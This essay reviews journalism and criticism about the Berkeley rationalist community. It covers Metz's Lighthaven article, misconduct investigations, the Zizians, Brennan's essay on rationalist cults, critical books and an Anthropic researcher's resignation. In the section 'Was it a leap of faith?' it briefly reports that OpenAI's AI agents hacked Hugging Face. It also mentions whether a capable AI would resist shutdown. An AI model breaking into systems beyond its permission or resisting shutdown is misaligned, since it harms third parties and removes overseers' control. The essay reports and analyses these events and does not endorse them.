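Cade Metz, whose 2021 article on Slate Star Codex caused much anger, wrote about the community again in August 2025, this time about its conference centre, Lighthaven, a former hotel. The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) begins by calling it "a temple to the pursuit of artificial intelligence". It has five buildings and a small park with roses, fountains and neoclassical statues. One building is called Bayes House, after the mathematician whose theorem rationalists use to revise their beliefs. According to Metz, a company owned by Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, bought the property for $16.5 million about three years earlier. Part of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency magnate later convicted of fraud, and Lightcone returned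 it in a court settlement.

Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, refused the paper's request for a tour. Some of Metz's most vivid details come instead from Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher who spent the summer of 2024 there on a training programme. She remembered stone cherubs, a glistening mirror at the foot of the stairs and a locked door with Yudkowsky's name on it. She said it all felt "mythic", and compared its appeal to that of the Manhattan Project.

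Almost everything else in the article supports the comparison with religion. People meet on Tuesday evenings to discuss the Sequences, "almost like a Bible study". Every December hundreds of people celebrate the winter solstice with songs and stories. At the most recent celebration, two singers performed a history of technology from the Stone Age to the colonisation of space. The master of ceremonies, Ozy Brennan, then warned that if humanity failed to deal with threats such as nuclear war and AI, "100 percent of the children will die". Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister who teaches theology, told Metz that religion is "text and story and ritual" and that all of this applied to Lighthaven.

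In this article, Metz leaves out the far right, which was prominent in his 2021 article, and covers complaints about eugenics and race science in part of a sentence. But he still tends to make the community's ideas sound more like doctrine than they are. He calls Roko's Basilisk, a scenario in which a future AI punishes people who didn't help create it, a "Rationalist belief", then calls it a thought experiment in the next sentence. He also writes that OpenAI's board members with rationalist and EA ties removed Sam Altman in 2023 because they could not trust him to build AI for humanity's benefit. Someone familiar with the board's thinking had told Marantz that the problem was governing the chief executive, "not any immediate existential safety issue". Both accounts can be true, but readers who saw only Metz's would probably think the board members acted out of rationalist or EA belief.

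Delio's definition is too broad to settle much, since a Burns supper also has a text, a story and a ritual, and nobody considers it a religion. Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain, made the more serious argument that cultish and fundamentalist religions get people to ignore problems "in the here and now" for the sake of "some fantastical future". This is a fair description of the harm the rationalists do if the danger from AI is imaginary, but if it is real, they are paying attention to a problem that others have missed. Epstein's argument therefore depends on whether the danger is real, which the comparison with religion can't establish.

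The rationalists deliberately built something like a congregation, and even wrote their own solstice songs. Marantz saw similar rituals at the group house but did not conclude that he had found a church. Metz shifts without warning between how the group spends its evenings and why its members believe what they do, which are separate matters.

### What "near-religious" adds

Metz writes that the technology industry has to reckon with what the rationalists believe, even if their "near-religious concerns about A.I." turn out to be mistaken. He doesn't judge whether the concerns are correct, but most readers will take "near-religious" to mean that the rationalists formed them without much evidence.

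The blogger Zack M. Davis, himself a critic of the rationalists at times, told Metz in an interview on 12 August 2025 that Metz could have written "their concerns about A.I." without losing any information. Metz replied that members of the community use the same language about themselves, or stronger. He also said that his job was to explain things to laypeople. They might take the warnings at face value, he said, without realising that nobody knows how to get from today's AI to a machine that could destroy humanity, a gap he called "a leap of faith".

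According to Davis, Metz said in the audio commentary accompanying the article that the rationalists' argument was "an argument based on faith". Davis answered that an uncertain argument is different from a leap of faith. In Davis's view, Metz could say that the argument was wrong, quote experts who rejected it, or even suggest that the rationalists were fooling themselves, but none of these is the same as saying that they rely on faith.

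As one piece of evidence, Davis cited METR, a group that tests what AI models can do. METR had found that the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, models would go from one-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks, or four working days, in just under three years. Metz replied that the same group had found that AI tools slowed programmers down, that trends sometimes stop, and that these trends were logarithmic rather than exponential.

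Trends do stop, which weakens any forecast that depends on one. The other two replies are poorer, because a tool can slow down an expert and still finish longer jobs by itself, and a quantity that doubles at regular intervals is growing exponentially by definition. But when Metz argued about trend lines, he treated the claim as empirical, and Davis told him that if he had said this in the article, it would have been great.

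Davis also raised Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, a story Metz himself broke. Hinton puts the chance of catastrophe above 50 per cent, and he is unlikely to have got the idea from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Metz said that many of Hinton's former students disagree with him. That is true, and it supports Davis's point that the question is a dispute among scientists.

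Some rationalists who read the interview thought Metz was acting in bad faith, but others were more generous. One argued that a technology reporter is right to tell the public that an obscure internet movement helped produce DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Another noted that many New York Times readers are religious and may not hear "near-religious" as an insult. That is fair, but the phrase "an argument based on faith" is much harder to read kindly.

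### Other visitors to the same courtyard

Metz's theme soon appeared elsewhere. In The Nerd Reich's *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley*, a critic of the technology industry quoted Epstein at length and added that Silicon Valley's new cult religion now had "a compound". The critic had stayed at the site a few times when it was a cheap hotel. Community members found the word "compound" funny. In *Every Bay Area "Walled Compound"*, the blogger davekasten wrote a comic story about ending up at Lighthaven yet again because it rents out rooms at short notice, and mocked journalists "with poor fact-checking skills".

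Reporters who went to Lightcone's Berkeley campus for conferences saw a less sinister place. In November 2025 the campus hosted a meeting of philosophers, scientists and rationalists on whether AI systems could be conscious. Platformer's *Inside the debate over AI consciousness* describes the atmosphere as "somewhere between a WeWork and the Shire". Transformer's *The very hard problem of AI consciousness*, by a writer who spent the weekend there, calls it "a rationalist-owned Berkeley campus". Lightcone turned Metz away, but journalists could evidently get in by attending an event.

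Cassie Thornton (2026), in *Public hands*, did the same with much less sympathy. A friend took her to Lighthaven one Monday evening for "anthropology", their private word for doing something disturbing. The event was for people who feared that AI would kill them. Thornton noticed the soft hands, the artificial grass, the gluten-free pizza and an espresso machine worth up to $16,000. The moderator kept referring to an audience of 500, but she counted about seventy, and later thirty.

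Thornton wrote the piece for the Oakland Review of Books, which filed it under "Vibe Reports". She qualifies the gossip she repeats about the place with a "maybe", and she mentions that she grew up in a cult, which may explain some of her alarm. When the moderator asked sceptics to raise their hands and sent them to another room with a panellist, she took it as a way of getting rid of them, though it could equally have been an invitation to argue.

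Thornton writes that the panellists discussed AI like the parents of a small child and seemed tickled when it misbehaved. She also observed that most of the people there made their living from AI in some way and had suddenly come to fear it. Gebru had made much the same complaint about money two years before. But Thornton also saw posters for a march from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's and on to City Hall to demand a pause in AI development, so at least some people at Lighthaven were prepared to oppose the companies in public.

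### Was it a leap of faith?

The panel that Thornton watched spent much of its time on an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI. The hack happened after Metz spoke to Davis. One of the panellists, from the safety group Redwood, had helped to uncover what happened. By October 2026 fears of losing control of AI had "burst into the national conversation", according to Marketplace's radio report *Only in San Francisco* (2026). The report comes from a picnic where people from startups, big technology companies and activist groups discussed how to prevent a catastrophe. It attributes the change to the hack, the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, and the alarming p(doom) figures that other insiders had given.

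The hack counts against Metz's version of the argument. The rationalists' case has several steps: AI becomes very capable, it does things its makers didn't intend, people fail to stop it, and everyone dies. In August 2025 Metz could say that the route from a chatbot to a dangerous machine was a matter of belief. A year later, AI agents had broken into another company's systems, an early step on that route, which the rationalists had described long before anyone could test it.

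The hack is much weaker evidence for the later steps. People discovered and investigated it, and it doesn't show that they would lose to a more capable system. Marcus, who expected serious incidents but not extinction, could cite it as fairly as Yudkowsky could, so it doesn't help in deciding between a p(doom) of 10 per cent and one of 99 per cent.

The insiders' figures need more care, because the laboratories and the Berkeley scene recruit from each other. Metz reports that the training programme Joseph attended leads to jobs at AI companies, and that researchers at companies such as Anthropic often choose who gets in. When an employee of one of these companies gives a high p(doom), outsiders usually can't tell whether it is based on what that person has seen at work or is an opinion they held before they joined.

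People who changed their minds are better witnesses. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, told Marantz that he had known about the theoretical risk for decades but thought it about as likely as an asteroid strike. After ChatGPT, he saw how quickly the models were improving and began to wonder whether the chance was 10 per cent. Yudkowsky changed his mind long before there was any such evidence. He co-founded his institute in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI sooner, decided as a precaution to study whether it might kill everyone, and concluded that he had been wrong.

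## What do the most critical accounts say, and how has the community answered?

Marantz and Metz wrote mostly about what people in Berkeley believe and how they live. Other writers have made more serious accusations, describing sexual abuse and mental breakdowns inside the community, and killings that prosecutors blame on members of a group that broke away from it. Some of these writers conclude that the public shouldn't trust the community's warnings about AI.

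### Sexual misconduct and mental breakdowns

In February 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in TIME that seven women connected to effective altruism described misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Much of the alleged abuse happened in the Bay Area, where many effective altruists are also rationalists. Alter interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. She checked the women's accounts against documents from the time and spoke to others involved and to people the women had confided in soon afterwards. Many of the women asked for anonymity because a small number of people control the movement's best jobs.

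Several women said that men with power over careers used polyamory to draw younger women, at least one of them a student, into relationships they didn't want. When someone complained, friends and mediators often worried about the man's career. One mediator was dating the accused man while she discussed his conduct with his accuser. The mediator told Alter that she hadn't considered it an official mediation.

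Alter also saw a document in which residents of a San Francisco house had discussed an accusation against one of its two leaders. One resident assumed that 1 to 10 per cent of people have committed sexual assault, and calculated a 27 to 96 per cent chance of living with someone who had "done something horrible". The arithmetic is right for a house of about 31 people. (At 1 per cent each, the chance that all 31 are innocent is 0.99 to the power of 31, or 73 per cent.) But it gives the chance that somebody in a house that large is guilty before anyone has complained. The residents already had a complaint against one of the leaders, which is evidence that Bayes' theorem would take into account. He denied the allegations and later resigned as co-leader.

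A month later Ellen Huet published an investigation in Bloomberg that dealt with the rationalists more directly. Based on interviews with eight women, she reported that harassment and abuse were common in the scene. Five women told her that men in it had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. At least three women appear by name in both articles, so Huet's eight can't simply be added to Alter's seven.

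Huet also described the strain of believing that the world may soon end. A former MIRI researcher spent three weeks in hospital in 2017 with delusions that she had destroyed parts of the world. Her job had sometimes involved imagining the worst tortures an AI could inflict, and she blamed her breakdown partly on the way her work mixed nightmare scenarios with real life. She had also taken psychedelics. Several people around her had similar episodes, and two people died by suicide. Cases like these can't show how much of the harm came from the ideas and how much from drugs or earlier illness.

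Some rationalists complained that Huet had left out most of the dates, which made old events seem current, and had not made clear that the community had since shut out some of the men. Another reader answered that women had mainly allowed identifying details when the community took their side. If so, the men who kept their standing would be the ones nobody could name. This is a good reply, and it means the named cases are a poor guide to the others.

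The organisations' own admissions are stronger evidence. In 2018 two people accused a man who had volunteered and worked for CFAR of abuse. They said he had abused them when they were 19 and he was about twice their age. A CFAR committee circulated a summary of its inquiry into earlier claims. The summary largely cleared him and called him "an ally". After an outcry, CFAR apologised for a "terribly inadequate" response, dissolved the committee and banned the man from its events.

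The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the Oxford charity that supports the movement, at first objected to Alter's article. Its community health team, which handles complaints, said it had banned some of the accused years earlier and had never heard of other cases. A law firm then investigated a director of CEA's parent organisation, Effective Ventures (EV), whom Alter had described but not named. In 2024 EV's boards announced that he had made repeated advances to younger and less influential women, and they banned him from their activities for two years. He called the general picture accurate and said he deeply regretted his actions. The employee who had handled the complaints was his friend, and she alerted the full boards only after the TIME article appeared. The boards found that her team had made "important mistakes", though not deliberate ones.

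CEA promised new policies, but they didn't prevent another failure. A former employee has since written that a colleague circulated a document describing her rape, and that senior staff who received it did nothing for about nine months. An outside investigator judged this to be sexual harassment under British law. She says CEA's chief executive apologized sincerely after the investigator reported.

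Neither article shows that abuse is more common in the community than elsewhere. The CEA employee told Alter that she received about 20 complaints a year, ranging from uncomfortable comments to much worse, but nobody can work out a rate without knowing how many people belong to the movement. The evidence that organisations mishandled complaints is much stronger, because CFAR and EV both admitted it.

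### The Zizians

In January 2025 a US border patrol agent died in a gun battle in Vermont with two members of a small group that outsiders call the Zizians, after the online name of Ziz LaSota. Reporters have linked the group to six deaths, and Wired and The Guardian traced its history that year. The Zizians came out of the rationalist community but had been its open enemies for years before the shooting. LaSota moved to the Bay Area out of concern about AI and attended CFAR events before turning against the organisation. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others who were protesting in masks and robes outside a CFAR gathering.

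The newsletter writer Max Read called the Zizians a "Rationalist cult" implicated in "at least six murders". That count overstates what is known, because one of the six dead was a Zizian who died in the Vermont gun battle, as Leslie mentions. Leslie also writes that most rationalists are appalled by the group.

The murder cases in Vermont and Pennsylvania are still open. Teresa Youngblut could receive the death penalty if a jury convicts her over the agent's death. Her lawyer said in July 2026 that he had waited 18 months for the prosecution's evidence and received little of it (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*). The defence also doubts the official account of the shooting (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). A hearing on 28 September was the first in more than a year (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

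Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko in June with murdering her parents in 2022. Ramer reported in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* that the authorities don't think she acted alone. LaSota plans to defend herself in a federal gun case, according to Fenton's (2026) *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*.

The fullest explanation from inside the community is by Ozy Brennan, who was master of ceremonies at the solstice Metz described. Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Asterisk magazine, August 2025) argues that the Zizians became violent because they had concluded from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, that you should always escalate when someone threatens you.

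The idea starts from the reasonable argument that a policy of refusing blackmail can protect you, even if refusing looks like the worse choice at the time, because a blackmailer who can predict that you will never pay gains nothing by threatening you. But this works only on people who adjust their behaviour to your policy. An officer who stops a car knows nothing about the driver's decision theory, so a driver who opens fire deters nobody and may get several people killed.

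Brennan is surer about the motive than the evidence allows. Brennan concedes that the essay's account of the group's internal life is "inherently speculative", because there are no former Zizians to interview, but then calls the interviewees "unequivocal" that beliefs caused the violence. The best support is that Zizians argued for this theory long before anyone died. Brennan also cites Maximilian Snyder, who is accused of murdering the main witness against several Zizians. Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so it is hard to attribute his alleged crime to a leader's personal control.

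### Why the community produces such groups

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. The essay draws on interviews with ten people who had been close to these groups. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees include Brennan's former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These ties led people who distrust reporters to speak with unusual candour, but also make the essay less independent than Alter's or Huet's work.

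Brennan partly blames the Sequences, which seem to promise that anyone who learns to think properly can solve their own problems and help save the world. The promise is false, and it appeals most to people who are ill, poor or lonely. Two rationalist virtues add to the danger: taking ideas seriously, which means acting on everything a belief implies, and agency, which means pursuing your goals even if you have to break rules. Someone who has both virtues and believes a bad theory can do a lot of harm.

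Leverage Research, an organisation in the same circle, set out to build a complete theory of the human mind. Its researchers questioned one another in sessions that could last many hours. At first they used "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people, but over time many came to believe that the occult could really manipulate the mind. In the end, rival factions fought with rituals. The researchers lived, worked and dated together, so they had few outsiders to tell them they were going wrong. But the teams with practical goals, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal.

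Brennan sees the same pattern elsewhere. Residents of Benton House, an early group house, believed just as strongly in the cause, but the house did them good. They learned to drive, found programming jobs and wrote posts for LessWrong. CFAR also passes Brennan's test, since it mostly tried its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped any techniques that didn't seem to help. That judgement is about CFAR's teaching methods, though, and its committee had defended the man accused in 2018, who led Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp that Brennan also considers dysfunctional.

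The essay can't establish whether rationalists form more such groups than other people do. One interviewee suspected that they are only "more interestingly dysfunctional", because a murder with a philosophical justification gets more attention than an ordinary one. Settling the question would require counting the rationalist groups that turned out well and making a comparable count for, say, churches or start-ups. Brennan's contrast between inward-looking groups and practical ones is better supported, because it compares rationalists with other rationalists.

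### Two books about the ideology

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in physics, attacks ideas more than people. He groups the rationalists with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts a "singularity" of runaway progress, and with billionaires who want to colonise space. In Becker's view, they all share a faith that technology will solve every problem, and this faith suits the billionaires because it makes the growth of their companies look like a duty to humanity. He also argues that most of the future they promise is implausible. Mars, for example, has poisonous soil, dangerous radiation and almost no breathable air.

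One of Becker's technical objections is that exponential trends end. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, is running into a limit set by the size of atoms. Becker is right about trends in general, and this is a serious problem for Kurzweil, whose forecasts extend such curves far into the future. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require unlimited growth. In a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asked how much each improvement in an AI's abilities would help produce the next one.

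Suppose that an AI's first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to its ability, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains will never total more than 20 points. If each round instead adds 90 per cent as much as the one before, the total approaches 100. The AI's ability levels off in both cases, as Becker says it must, but it may do so below human ability in the first case and far above it in the second. His objection refutes endless improvement but leaves open whether AI could far surpass humans, which is what worries Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky can't show from first principles that the returns will be high enough for that.

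Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, likens AI companies to colonial empires, which seized land and labour in the name of progress. Hao treats the doomers and the people racing to build AI as rival factions that share a nearly religious belief in AGI. She contends that while they argue over who should control it, badly paid data workers and the communities around data centres are harmed.

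The best-known reply from effective altruists came from Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruism group in Washington. He showed that, because of a unit error, Hao had overstated a planned Chilean data centre's water use relative to the surrounding town's by a factor of about a thousand. Hao acknowledged the mistake, which was serious but has little to do with her account of AI safety. The weak point of that account is its assumption that attention to extinction comes at the expense of attention to workers, which might be true but needs evidence of its own.

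### Coxon's resignation and the question of trust

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI working to make models more capable. He wrote in a post that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) reports that more than a hundred million people viewed the post within a day, though view counts can include repeat views by the same person. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within ten years at more than one in ten.

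In a commentary essay, software engineer Ian Duncan argues that people need to know who is giving the warning in order to judge it. He describes a scene in which friends, lovers and funders also run the institutions that ask for the public's trust. He also mentions the solstice, coercive workshops, the Zizians and a blogger who wanted to abolish democracy. He says the members are "not a secret society", but his list encourages readers to hold each of them responsible for all the others. Coxon fits this description poorly. He had spent his career improving models, and he lost money by leaving two months before his shares vested.

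The concern about overlapping ties applies even where there is no scandal. Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023) traced the funding of AI safety and found a set of tightly connected communities. A person who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* may look for others to discuss it with, find the movement's forums, and get career advice from an organisation in the same network. A former head of CEA told Huet that people also deferred to high-status members who said AI was the most important problem. If a hundred members of such a network give similar estimates of the danger, their agreement may be little stronger as evidence than the opinion of the few people they all listened to.

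A group's conduct is evidence when the group asks people to take its word for something. Outsiders can't check what Hubinger has seen inside Anthropic, so his honesty, judgement and interests affect how much weight his estimate deserves. Conduct matters even more when a group asks to supervise others. An organisation that let a friend of the accused handle complaints should expect hard questions if it proposes to audit AI companies, because an auditor must be able to act against friends. Duncan's criticism is strongest on this point, and it supports specific remedies, such as disclosing personal and financial ties and bringing in evaluators from outside the network.

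But an argument that people can check for themselves doesn't depend on who makes it. Whether a capable AI would resist being switched off depends on how such systems work, not on what happened in a group house. Coxon's post contains both kinds of claim. Hubinger's agreement is good evidence of what people at the laboratories believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

Brennan uses the community's history to make a better objection to its argument, that people should trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it gets. The argument that very capable AI would lead to everyone's death has at least four steps. If four steps are each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, the conclusion is only 41 per cent likely. Someone who finds each step convincing should be much less convinced of the conclusion, and Yudkowsky's 99 per cent would require near-certainty at every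 step. Even so, 41 per cent is about four times the risk that Katja Grace called unacceptable. Brennan also observes that rationalists have been most clearly right about events in the outside world, such as the pandemic, and most badly wrong about human psychology. That record is a reason to take their warnings about AI more seriously than their theories of the mind.

The same test applies to people who dismiss the warnings. Elon Musk, who was building his own frontier AI laboratory, called the Coxon affair a psy-op, meaning a campaign of psychological manipulation. His business is a reason not to take his word for it, but it doesn't prove him wrong.
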